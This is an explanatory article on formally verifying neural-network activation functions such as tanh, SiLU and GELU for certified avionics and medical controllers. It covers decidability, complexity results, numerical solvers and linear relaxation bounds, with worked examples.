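# Formal verification of neural network activation functions for certified flight and medical software

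## What is an activation function, and what must a certifier know about it?

An activation function is the one-variable nonlinear function that an artificial neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Neurons connected in layers form a neural network. A neural controller is a network that maps measurements of a physical system, such as position or blood glucose, to commands, such as a thrust direction or an insulin dose. Neural controllers are often small. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (Holt, Origer and Izzo, 2025) describes spacecraft controllers trained at the European Space Agency with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, for a total of 96 hidden activation functions and about 2,500 adjustable numbers.

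Before a neural network can be used in a certified aircraft or an approved medical device, an authority must accept the evidence that it behaves safely. Testing supplies part of that evidence. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a stated requirement, can supply another part. Activation functions cause most of the difficulty in formally verifying neural networks.

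### From one neuron to a network

A neuron with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ has a weight $w_j$ for each input and one further number $b$, the bias. It computes

$$z = w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b, \qquad a=\varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function, $z$ the pre-activation and $a$ the neuron's output. Training adjusts the weights and biases. A layer is a group of neurons that read the same inputs. With a layer's weights in a matrix $W$ and its biases in a vector $b$, a two-layer network is

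$$f(x)=W_2\,\varphi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,$$

and $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. Here is a complete network with one input and two tanh neurons:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\tanh(2000x-1008)-\tfrac12\tanh(2000x-1012).$$

Without the two tanh functions, the formula reduces to the constant 2, whatever $x$ is. Similarly, in any network without the activation function $\varphi$, extra layers add nothing and the response has no bends, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

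### The standard functions

Six fixed activation functions cover most of what follows.

| Function | Formula | Range | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | $[0,\infty)$ | Flat at zero, then a straight line of slope 1, with a kink at the origin |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ | $(0,1)$ | An S-shaped rise, steepest at the origin |
| Tanh | $(e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$ | $(-1,1)$ | The same S, stretched and centred on zero |
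| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^x)$ | $(0,\infty)$ | ReLU with a rounded corner |
| SiLU (or Swish) | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | about $[-0.278,\infty)$ | A shallow dip left of zero, then nearly a straight line |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution | about $[-0.170,\infty)$ | Like SiLU, with a shallower dip |

ReLU consists of straight pieces. The other five are smooth activation functions: they have derivatives of every order at every point.

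Small differences between activation functions matter to a proof. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus never decrease, so their values at the two ends of an interval give their exact range on it. SiLU and GELU decrease over part of their input range. On the interval from −2 to 0, SiLU equals about −0.238 at one end and 0 at the other but dips to −0.278 in between, so a tool that checked only the ends would report a false lower bound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a widely used survey of the field, assumes that activation functions never decrease, which rules out both SiLU and GELU. GELU is defined using the normal distribution, but some software replaces this with a formula that is faster to compute, which zhongkuima's *Beyond ReLU* gives as $0.5x\,(1+\tanh[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x+0.044715x^3)])$. The two curves lie very close together, but they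 are different functions, so a certifier has to know which one the software uses.

A learned activation function has a shape that training sets along with the weights. The idea goes back at least to 1992, when, according to *A survey on modern trainable activation functions* (2020), Piazza and colleagues proposed polynomials with adjustable coefficients. The simplest version in use today learns only the slope of ReLU's negative half. More flexible ones use splines, which are polynomial pieces joined end to end. In *Learning activation functions from data using cubic spline interpolation* (2016) every neuron learns its own spline by moving a set of control points. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) describes a family built from rational functions,

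$$\varphi(x)=\frac{a_0+a_1x+\dots+a_mx^m}{b_0+b_1x+\dots+b_nx^n},$$

whose coefficients $a_i$ and $b_j$ all come from training. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks go further and put a separate learned function on every connection. Once training ends the coefficients are plain numbers, so a learned function is as definite as tanh. The trouble is that nobody has studied that particular curve before, and the next neuron may have a different one.

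### Why controllers often use smooth functions

The output of a ReLU network is continuous, but its slope jumps wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so a motor that follows the output receives commands with the same jumps in slope. In *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024) trained tanh networks to swing up and balance a pendulum on a moving cart. The networks imitated model predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans the best commands over a short horizon and applies the first. The researchers consider ReLU well suited to linear systems, where the exact solution consists of straight pieces. They chose tanh for nonlinear systems because it yields the smooth commands that practitioners favour.

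Tanh also keeps a command within limits. If a rudder can move 30 degrees either way, a final output of $30\tanh(z)$ can never exceed that range. The controllers in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) use tanh this way, and limiting $z$ before applying tanh worked slightly better there than clipping the command to its bounds.

Derivatives are the other attraction. Holt and his co-authors replaced ReLU with softplus in the controllers they trained by trial and error, because their method of computing trajectories needs a differentiable network. Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, ran into the problem directly. They had trained a ReLU network to predict the peak temperature of steel under a moving laser and placed it inside a controller that plans with derivatives. The kinks stalled or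 destabilised the planning software. They kept the trained weights and swapped each ReLU for

$$\tfrac12\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+10^{-6}}\right),$$

which differs from ReLU by at most 0.0005. That is tiny beside the network's prediction error, as they point out. It still means that the network in the controller was no longer quite the network they had trained, and a proof about the ReLU version would not automatically cover it.

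Some stability proofs rely on the same properties. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) studies a tanh controller for a reaction–diffusion process and uses the fact that the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1. Two outputs of tanh therefore never differ by more than their inputs. ReLU has the same slope limits, so this property alone is not a reason to prefer a smooth function. The slopes of SiLU and GELU can exceed 1, reaching about 1.10 and 1.13.

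Smooth activation functions don't always outperform ReLU. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) reports nearly identical performance on a control task for ReLU and the exponential linear unit, whose negative half is a curve that levels off. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) names ReLU and tanh as the most widely used choices in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, so a certifier should expect to see both smooth and non-smooth functions.

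### The question a proof has to answer

Verification of a neural network usually starts from two sets. The input set $X$ is often a box, meaning that each measurement lies between a lower and an upper limit. The output set $Y$ contains the acceptable commands. The question is whether

$$f(x)\in Y \quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition.

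Testing can miss a violation in the two-neuron network above when $X$ is the interval from 0 to 1 and the output must never exceed 0.5. Tests at 0, 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1 give 101 outputs close to zero, the largest about 0.0000001. But at $x=0.505$ the output is 0.964. The output exceeds 0.5 on an interval about 0.002 wide, between two test points, and a thousand random tests would miss that interval roughly one time in seven. A finer grid would catch this violation, but with six inputs, a grid with the original spacing has about a trillion points and still has gaps. Finite testing can prove the requirement only if the tester also knows how fast the output can change between the points, which has to be worked out from the weights and the activation function.

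This example is artificial because it uses weights of 2,000, but the laser controller had the same problem. Halilovic and his colleagues compared two prediction networks on a scanning path absent from their training data, and their typical errors were similar, at 13.0 and 14.2 kelvin. When the controller was simulated with each network, the steel exceeded its 800-kelvin limit by 51.1 kelvin with one and 1.4 kelvin with the other. The danger arose when the path turned sharply back into hot metal while the temperature was already near the limit. Random tests seldom included that situation, but the controller keeps the temperature near the limit all the time.

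A proof has to cover all the inputs at once. This is easy for a single weighted sum over a box of inputs, because the sum is largest at a corner and the signs of the weights show which one. Activation functions make the proof harder. Each ReLU is either off or on, so $n$ of them can produce up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $8\times10^{28}$ for a ReLU network with 96 hidden neurons. In practice, many neurons stay either on or off throughout the box, which reduces the number of combinations. A smooth activation function has no finite list of straight pieces to enumerate, so a verifier must enclose the curve, typically between two straight lines (a linear relaxation), and accept some error.

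*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ties that worst-case running time to the number of nonlinearities and says that verification becomes difficult in practice above a few million neurons. By that measure, a flight controller with a hundred neurons looks tractable. However, most verification methods assume ReLU networks (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025), and many control engineers have good reasons to use other activation functions.

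### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property holds. It can report that the property holds, that it fails (ideally with an input that shows the failure), or that the result is inconclusive. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property.

Suppose a verifier uses only the fact that tanh lies between −1 and 1. For the two-neuron network, it correctly bounds the output between −1 and 1. The output is always positive, because the first tanh is always larger than the second. But the verifier treats the two neurons as unrelated, so it cannot exclude −1. If asked whether the output always stays above −0.5, it returns "unknown". This verifier is sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026) likewise explains "don't know" results as cases where the bounds enclose the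 true values but are too loose to prove the property.

Incompleteness wastes time and sometimes forces a redesign. Unsoundness is far worse, because an unsound tool can prove something false. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound. They also caution that a tool may be sound only for an idealised program, which matters for neural networks because the tool may assume exact real numbers while the real program rounds.

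### Verification is not certification

Kwiatkowska and Zhang, like much of the research literature, use "certification" to mean a provable guarantee about a network's decision. In aviation, regulators use it to mean an authority's formal recognition, after an assessment, that a product meets the applicable requirements, and the process ends with the issue of a certificate. The authority considers a whole body of evidence, in which formal verification may supply one item, a mathematical result about one artefact, alongside reviews, test records and hazard analyses. A network can have a flawless proof and still not be certified, perhaps because the proof covered the wrong property. Regulators have long approved conventional aircraft software mostly on the basis of tests and reviews.

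The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration describe development assurance, which is planned and documented control over how a team builds and checks a product, as the common way to certify complex airborne systems. The degree of control depends on the design assurance level, a letter from A to E that reflects the worst effect of a failure. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) lists the effects for software, from A to E, as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and none. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What is safety-certifiable avionics hardware that meets Design Assurance Levels (DAL)?* (2016) describes the corresponding hardware levels. Some loss of life is possible at level B, serious injuries are likely at C, conditions are minor and not life-threatening at D, and a failure at E affects neither the aircraft's capability nor the pilot's workload.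 The same tanh network could therefore fall under level A in a flight control computer and level E in a seat-back screen.

### From the formula to the regulator

The argument that a neural controller is safe enough to approve has seven steps, and a gap in any of them leaves the approval unsupported.

1. The formula: an exact statement of the activation function, including the coefficients if training set its shape.
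2. The bound: a proved enclosure of that function on each interval where the network uses it.
3. The network: a combination of those bounds, layer by layer, into a statement about the output.
4. The closed loop: a proof that the aircraft or the patient stays safe while the network's commands change the very measurements it receives next.
5. The code: evidence that the running program matches the mathematics. The pendulum controller of Hose and his colleagues, for example, reads tanh from a lookup table and rounds to single precision.
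6. The verifier: grounds for trusting the program that produced the proof.
7. The regulator: acceptance of the result as evidence for a requirement that the authority actually imposes.

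## Can the function be written in closed form, and does that make questions about it decidable?

A closed form is an explicit finite formula built from a stated list of operations and functions, so whether an activation function has one depends on the list. For example, tanh has the closed form $(e^x-e^{-x})/(e^x+e^{-x})$ if the list contains the exponential function and the four arithmetic operations, but it has none if the list contains only the arithmetic operations. Mathematicians most often use the list that defines the elementary functions: constants, the four arithmetic operations, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses, in any combination.

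| Activation function | What the formula needs beyond arithmetic | Elementary? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A maximum, or a square root: $(x+\sqrt{x^2})/2$ | Yes |
| Spline | A rule for choosing the piece | Yes, a polynomial on each piece |
| Sigmoid, tanh, SiLU | The exponential | Yes |
| Softplus | The exponential and the logarithm | Yes |
| GELU, tanh version | The exponential | Yes |
| GELU, exact version | The error function | No |

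The error function is an integral,

$$\operatorname{erf}(x)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^x e^{-t^2}\,dt,$$

and the work of the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Liouville implies that no elementary formula equals it. This is no obstacle to computing exact GELU. Standard mathematical libraries evaluate the error function much as they evaluate the exponential, and they only approximate either one.

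### Two functions called GELU

Software uses the name GELU both for the tanh version, whose formula the introduction gave, and for the exact function $x\,\Phi(x)$, which in terms of the error function is

$$\frac{x}{2}\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

The exact GELU and its tanh approximation differ most near $x=\pm 2.7$, by about 0.00047. At $x=-2.7$, the exact function equals −0.00936 and the approximation equals −0.00889, a 5% difference.

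Later weights can enlarge the difference. If a neuron adds up 32 GELU outputs with weights of size 2, its sum could be off by 0.03, and further layers could enlarge that again. A proof about one version therefore applies to the other only if someone bounds the accumulated difference and the proof's margin is larger than that bound.

### Which questions an algorithm can always settle

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in the class correctly and always finishes. For a neural network $f$, the question is whether any input in the set $X$ produces an output outside the acceptable set $Y$. Whether this is decidable depends on the operations in $f$.

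Exact verification of a ReLU network is decidable because each ReLU is either on or off, which gives a finite number of cases. Each case is a list of linear inequalities that linear programming can settle. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, and the output must not exceed 1 for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The two ReLUs give four cases. When both are on, the output is $x+(1-x)=1$. When only one is on, $x$ must be an endpoint of the interval, where the output is again 1. Both can't be off, because $x$ would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1 on the interval.

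**Polynomials and roots.** In 1948, Alfred Tarski published a method that decides any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. It works by eliminating variables. For example, "some real $x$ satisfies $x^2+bx+c=0$" is equivalent to $b^2-4c\ge0$, which no longer mentions $x$. Division and square roots can also be rewritten as polynomial conditions. For example, $y=\sqrt u$ means that $y\ge0$ and $y^2=u$. Sets that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe are called semialgebraic.

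Let $\varphi(x)$ be the spline that equals 0 for negative $x$, $x^2$ from 0 to 1, and $2x-1$ beyond 1. The pieces join without a kink, and three polynomial conditions describe the function. Tarski's theorem applies to any network of such functions, and to any network of rational functions with known coefficients, so a learned activation function is often easier to reason about than tanh. A design that adds a SiLU term to each spline loses this advantage because SiLU contains an exponential.

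A decidable question may still take too long to answer in practice. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025), in *Polynomial, Trigonometric, and Tropical Activations*, trained large language and image networks with polynomial activation functions and proved that every such network is itself one polynomial in its inputs. With cubic activation functions, three hidden layers and six inputs, that polynomial has degree 27 and can have 1.1 million coefficients. The best-known general decision method for polynomials, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

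Tarski also asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when the exponential function is added, which is known as Tarski's exponential function problem. The question matters for sigmoid networks because $y=\sigma(z)$ is equivalent to $y(1+e^{-z})=1$. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that an algorithm for deciding this extended theory would also give one for deciding every verification question about networks with sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, and vice versa.

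The difficult case is an exact tie, where the two quantities being compared are equal. If the largest output of a tanh network is 0.49 and the limit is 0.5, a sufficiently accurate calculation will show that the network is safe. But if the largest output is exactly 0.5, computing more digits only narrows the interval around 0.5 and never establishes whether the output exceeds the limit. Some ties can be proved with algebra, such as $2\sigma(2x)-1=\tanh(x)$, which holds for every $x$. If every tie had an algebraic proof, an algorithm that searched for one while computing more digits would always finish.

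Schanuel's conjecture would supply roughly that guarantee. It concerns complex numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients do. According to the conjecture, at least $n$ of the $2n$ numbers

$$z_1,\dots,z_n,\;e^{z_1},\dots,e^{z_n}$$

are algebraically independent, so that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them. Taking $z_1=1$ and $z_2=e$, for instance, the conjecture implies that no such polynomial links $e$ and $e^e$. Nobody has proved even that. Nested exponentials of this kind arise as soon as one layer of sigmoids feeds another.

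Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that Tarski's exponential problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a verifier for sigmoid controllers, applies the same reasoning to networks with rational weights. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of the Macintyre–Wilkie theorem that also assumes the conjecture. Without the conjecture, the paper proves a weaker property than decidability, for the exponential on the interval from −1 to 1.

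Both problems were still open in autumn 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes the decidability of the exponential case as a conjecture. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, October 2026) and *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) both describe Schanuel's conjecture as unsolved. The date matters because AI systems settled several famous problems that autumn.

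A proof of the conjecture would not settle decidability for exact GELU, because the Macintyre–Wilkie theorem covers formulas built from polynomials and the exponential. These include the tanh version of GELU but not the error function, which exact GELU uses. Questions about trigonometric activation functions, which Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim also trained, can be undecidable even if the conjecture is true. A formula that uses sine on the whole real line can define the integers, and questions about integer solutions of polynomial equations are undecidable. This argument does not apply to a controller with bounded inputs, which uses sine only on a bounded interval.

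### Accepting a small margin

Engineers rarely need to distinguish an output of exactly 0.5 from one that is larger by $10^{-40}$. A δ-decision procedure takes advantage of this. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the procedure gives one of two answers:

- No violation exists.
- A violation exists if every limit is loosened by δ.

Suppose a command must not exceed 0.5 and δ is 0.001. The procedure must report no violation if the largest command is 0.49, and a possible violation if it is 0.51. If it is 0.4995, either answer is correct. A report of no violation therefore proves the original requirement, but a report of a possible violation may be a false alarm. The engineer can respond to an alarm by choosing a smaller δ or redesigning the controller to leave more margin.

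A problem is δ-decidable if such a procedure always finishes. *Verisig* explains that it is enough for the activation functions to be Type 2 computable, which means roughly that a program can calculate them to any requested accuracy from sufficiently accurate inputs. Sigmoid, tanh and exact GELU all qualify. On a bounded set of inputs, therefore, neither the lack of an elementary formula nor the uncertainty about Schanuel's conjecture prevents a proof.

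### How hard the problem remains

A margin removes the exact ties, but the verifier still has to search through the combinations of neuron behaviour. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (November 2026) measured this remaining work. They define δ-robust verification using a target region, which for a safety question is the set of unacceptable outputs. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the region, and "no" if every input keeps the output more than 2δ away. They exclude the cases in between, where either answer would do.

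If outputs of 0.5 and above are unacceptable and δ is 0.01, the algorithm must raise an alarm when the output can reach 0.49 and give the all-clear when it always stays below 0.48. "Robust" here refers to this tolerance around the output limit. Elsewhere in the neural network literature, it usually means that small changes to the input do not change the decision.

Bournez and colleagues proved that δ-robust verification is NP-complete, even for networks with only six neurons per layer, if the activation function meets three conditions:

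- It is continuous and is not a polynomial.
- At some point it has a continuous derivative that is not zero.
- A program can compute it in polynomial time, along with a limit on how steep it gets on any bounded interval.

Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, SiLU, GELU and ReLU all meet these conditions. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a "yes" answer using a short piece of evidence, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. In verification, "yes" means that a violation exists, and the evidence is an input that causes it. No comparably short evidence is known to exist for every "no" answer, which helps explain why proving a controller safe can take far more work than showing that it is unsafe.

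Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. For tanh and many other smooth activation functions, exact verification has not been placed in any of the usual complexity classes, because nobody has shown unconditionally that it is decidable. The tolerance reduces the difficulty for these functions only to that of ReLU.

An NP-complete problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, does. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each published a disproof. One simplified version solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time about $2^{\varepsilon n}$, times a polynomial factor, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead,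 Long Live SH*, consider it plausible that no algorithm runs in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The disproofs therefore don't make large networks easy to verify.

Depth matters more than width in these results. Bournez and his colleagues also studied ReLU networks with four neurons per layer whose output becomes their next input. A controller in a feedback loop has a similar structure. Deciding whether the output can reach a given region within a limited number of steps is NP-complete if the limit is written as a row of marks, one per step. If the limit is written in binary, a short number can stand for an enormous count of steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which is much harder. With no limit, it is undecidable.

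These are worst-case results, proved with networks that Bournez and his colleagues built to imitate a general-purpose computer. The networks store the computer's memory in the digits of a few real numbers and multiply by four whenever the memory shifts. A trained controller that damps disturbances behaves very differently. Bournez and his colleagues suspect that the problem gets easier for networks that never increase the distance between points, and they say that their analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. NP-completeness therefore doesn't imply that a controller with 96 neurons can't be verified.

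### Replacing tanh with an algebraic function

Another way to avoid the exponential is to choose a different activation function before training. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose this substitute for tanh:

$$s(x)=\frac{cx}{\sqrt{1+(cx)^2}}, \qquad c>0.$$

Like tanh, $s$ is smooth, always increases, satisfies $s(-x)=-s(x)$ and levels off at −1 and 1. Unlike tanh, it is semialgebraic: $y=s(x)$ holds exactly when

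$$xy\ge0 \quad\text{and}\quad y^2\left(1+(cx)^2\right)=(cx)^2.$$

Tarski's theorem therefore applies to networks that use $s$. The researchers chose $s$ for proofs that a controlled system settles down, which use polynomial conditions like these.

The substitute $s$ only approximates tanh. With $c=1.171$, the value the researchers use in their comparison, the two functions differ by up to about 0.044, nearly a hundred times the gap between the two versions of GELU. The substitute also levels off more slowly, reaching 0.986 at $x=5$, where tanh is 0.9999. Its slope at zero is $c$, so with $c=1.171$ any argument that requires a slope of at most 1 no longer applies. Setting $c=1$ brings the slope back within that limit but widens the largest gap to about 0.074.

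The difference between $s$ and tanh doesn't matter if the engineers train and deploy the network with $s$, because the proof is then about the function in use. If the deployed network uses tanh, the proof has to account for the difference. Detailleur and his co-authors do this by writing tanh as $s$ plus an unknown error within a fixed band. At $c=1.171$, a band of 0.045 either way is wide enough to contain the error. The proof must then hold for every error in the band at every neuron, so it may fail even if the real controller is safe.

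They similarly replace softplus with $\tfrac{x}{2}+\sqrt{c+(x/2)^2}$. Halilovic and his colleagues use the same formula, with a much smaller constant, $c=2.5\times10^{-7}$, as the smoothed ReLU in their laser controller, so Tarski's theorem also covers their network.

### Does solving the equations amount to a proof?

Grimm, Tollner and colleagues (2024), in *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks*, use closed forms more directly. They write each neuron as two equations, one for its weighted sum and one for its activation function, and add the limits on the inputs as constraints. A numerical solver then searches for the smallest and largest outputs. They consider the network verified on that set of inputs if both outputs lie within the range for the expected decision. The equations describe the network exactly, and non-monotonic functions such as SiLU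 need no special treatment.

One method requires activation functions that are continuously differentiable and have a closed form, so it replaces ReLU with a "modified ReLU", $(\sqrt{x^2}+x)/2$. This formula is in closed form, but because $\sqrt{x^2}$ is the absolute value of $x$, it equals ReLU everywhere and is still not differentiable at zero.

The more serious problem is that the solver's answer does not prove that an output stays above a limit. A solver that minimises an output returns an input and the output there, which shows only that the true minimum is no higher than that value. The proof requires a lower bound on the true minimum. Many solvers follow the slope from a starting point and stop where the function looks flat, so they can easily miss the true minimum or maximum.

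The two-tanh network from the introduction, for example, is smooth and elementary, and its output peaks at 0.964 near $x=0.505$. If a solver starts searching for the largest output at $x=0.2$, both the output and the slope there are exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the solver stops and reports a maximum of zero. Anyone who relied on this would wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 0.5.

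A numerical optimum amounts to a proof if the problem is convex, so that every local minimum is also the overall minimum, but the equations of a trained network seldom have this property. It also amounts to a proof if the solver divides up the whole input set and keeps a guaranteed bound on every part, with rounding errors included. A violation is much easier to prove, because anyone can evaluate the network at the reported input. Grimm and colleagues specify only a nonlinear solver and do not require a guaranteed bound, so their positive results are evidence of safety but not proof.

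In one of their examples, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and SiLU activation functions sorted points into three classes. On a small square of inputs, the lowest score the solver found for the expected class was 1.434, and the highest it found for any other class was 1.373. If the true maximum for that other class had been 0.07 higher than the solver found, the two ranges would have overlapped and the test would have failed.

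Another network chose among five responses for an emergency braking system, based on speed and distance to an obstacle. For speeds from 50 to 60 and distances from 150 to 200, the expected answer was "do nothing". Its lowest score was 49.3 and the highest score for "warning" was 58.4, so the test was inconclusive. Grimm and colleagues then split the distances into three ranges, and "do nothing" came out ahead in each:

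| Distance | Lowest score, "do nothing" | Highest score, "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 160 | 49.3 | 44.9 |
| 160 to 170 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| 170 to 200 | 59.1 | 58.4 |

The original test failed because it compared scores from different situations. The lowest score for "do nothing" occurred at short distances, while the highest score for "warning" occurred at long ones. Splitting the inputs reduced this mismatch, but minimising the difference between the two scores would have addressed it directly.

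In a third example, a network classified iris flowers from four measurements confined to a closed, bounded box. A continuous function on such a box always has a finite minimum and maximum, but the solver returned minus infinity and plus infinity as the extreme scores for two of the three species. The search had failed, so the correct verdict is "unknown". Grimm and colleagues concluded that they could not verify the network and suggested that the dataset might be too small to train it reliably, but the failed search is not evidence about the flowers or the training data.

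Even roughly calculating each neuron's range, layer by layer, would have given finite limits for the iris network. These limits may be too loose to settle the question, but they are guaranteed to hold, and a solver can tighten them by splitting up the inputs. Computing them requires proved upper and lower bounds on the activation function over each interval, whether or not the function has a closed form.

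## How is a smooth activation function bounded?

The simplest proven bound on an activation function is an interval that contains all its possible outputs. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation always lies between $l$ and $u$. If the function never decreases, as is true of tanh, its values at $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 2, these are about −0.762 and 0.964.

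On any interval, SiLU and GELU take their largest value at one of the endpoints, but their smallest may be at the bottom of the dip. The value there is about −0.2785 for SiLU, near $x=-1.278$, and about −0.1700 for GELU, near $x=-0.752$. A verifier can store these two values, rounded down, and use them as lower bounds whenever the interval might contain the minimum.

To bound a weighted sum from below, a verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's interval and each negative weight by the upper end, then adds the products and the bias. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. The verifier alternates between bounding sums and bounding activation functions to propagate a box of inputs through the whole network, which takes little more computation than running the network twice.

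These bounds are always true, but they tend to widen from layer to layer because separate intervals don't record which values occur together. For example, suppose a network without activation functions has two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes $s=(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $d=(x_1-x_2)/2$, and the next computes $s+d$ and $s-d$, which are $x_1$ and $x_2$ again. Both $s$ and $d$ lie between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts $s+d$ between −2 and 2, even though $s$ equals 1 only when both inputs equal 1, and then $d$ is 0. Ten such pairs of layers widen the intervals 1,024 times, although the outputs still equal the inputs. Tanh would keep the intervals between −1 and 1, but an interval that wide is usually no help in a proof.

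### Two lines around the curve

A linear relaxation preserves the link between a neuron's input and its output. It consists of two lines that satisfy

$$\alpha_L x+\beta_L\;\le\;\varphi(x)\;\le\;\alpha_U x+\beta_U \quad\text{for all } x\in[l,u].$$

Sigmoid and tanh are convex (they curve upwards) for negative $x$ and concave (they curve downwards) for positive $x$, with an inflection point at zero. A convex curve lies below its secant, the line through its two endpoints, and above each of its tangents. For a concave curve the two swap places. That leaves three cases:

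| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Convex part, $u\le0$ | Secant | Tangent at any point of the interval |
| Concave part, $l\ge0$ | Tangent at any point of the interval | Secant |
| Crossing zero, $l<0<u$ | Line from the left end that touches the curve at some $d\ge0$ | Line from the right end that touches the curve at some $d\le0$ |

In the third case, the tangent point of the upper line solves

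$$\frac{\varphi(d)-\varphi(l)}{d-l}=\varphi'(d), \qquad d\ge 0.$$

The left side of the equation is the slope of the line from the left end, $l$, to the point at $d$, and the right side is the slope of the curve at $d$. The lower line uses the same equation, but with $u$ in place of $l$ and with $d\le0$. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents these rules as part of a method called CROWN, which finds $d$ by binary search.

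If $d$ falls beyond the right end of the interval, the secant is the upper line. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) gives a test that avoids the search. The secant is valid if the curve at $u$ is at least as steep as the secant. On the interval from −1 to 0.3, for example, tanh has slope 0.915 at the right end and the secant has slope 0.810, so the secant is valid.

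GELU needs more cases because it has two inflection points. It is convex between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and concave outside that interval (*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, 2026). Within any one of these three regions, the secant and tangent rules apply unchanged.

### Tanh on the interval from −1 to 2

This interval crosses zero. The slope of tanh at $d$ is $1-\tanh^2 d$, so the two tangent points solve

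$$\frac{\tanh d+0.7616}{d+1}=1-\tanh^2 d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.9640-\tanh d}{2-d}=1-\tanh^2 d.$$

The upper line touches the curve at $d\approx0.458$ with slope 0.816, and the lower line touches it at $d\approx-0.770$ with slope 0.582. With suitable rounding, the enclosure is

$$0.582x-0.200\;\le\;\tanh x\;\le\;0.816x+0.055.$$

The proof treats each side of zero separately, starting with the upper line, $0.816x+0.055$. Between 0 and 2, $\tanh x-0.816x$ is concave and peaks where $1-\tanh^2x=0.816$, at $x\approx0.459$. Its value there is 0.0547, which is less than 0.055, so the line stays above the curve. Between −1 and 0, tanh is convex, so it lies on or below the chord connecting its endpoints. The chord equals −0.7616 at −1 and 0 at 0, while the line equals −0.761 and 0.055. The line is above the chord at both ends, so it is above the chord, and therefore the curve, everywhere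 between them.

The lower line, $0.582x-0.200$, stays below tanh between −1 and 2. Between −1 and 0, $\tanh x-0.582x$ is convex and its minimum is −0.1988, which is greater than −0.200. Between 0 and 2, tanh is concave, so it lies on or above the chord from (0, 0) to (2, 0.96403). The line equals −0.200 and 0.96400 at those two ends, so it stays below the chord and therefore below tanh.

The direction of rounding matters. Rounding the coefficients of the exact upper line to the nearest four decimals gives $0.8162x+0.0546$, which is about 0.000006 below tanh at $x=-1$ and so is not an upper bound.

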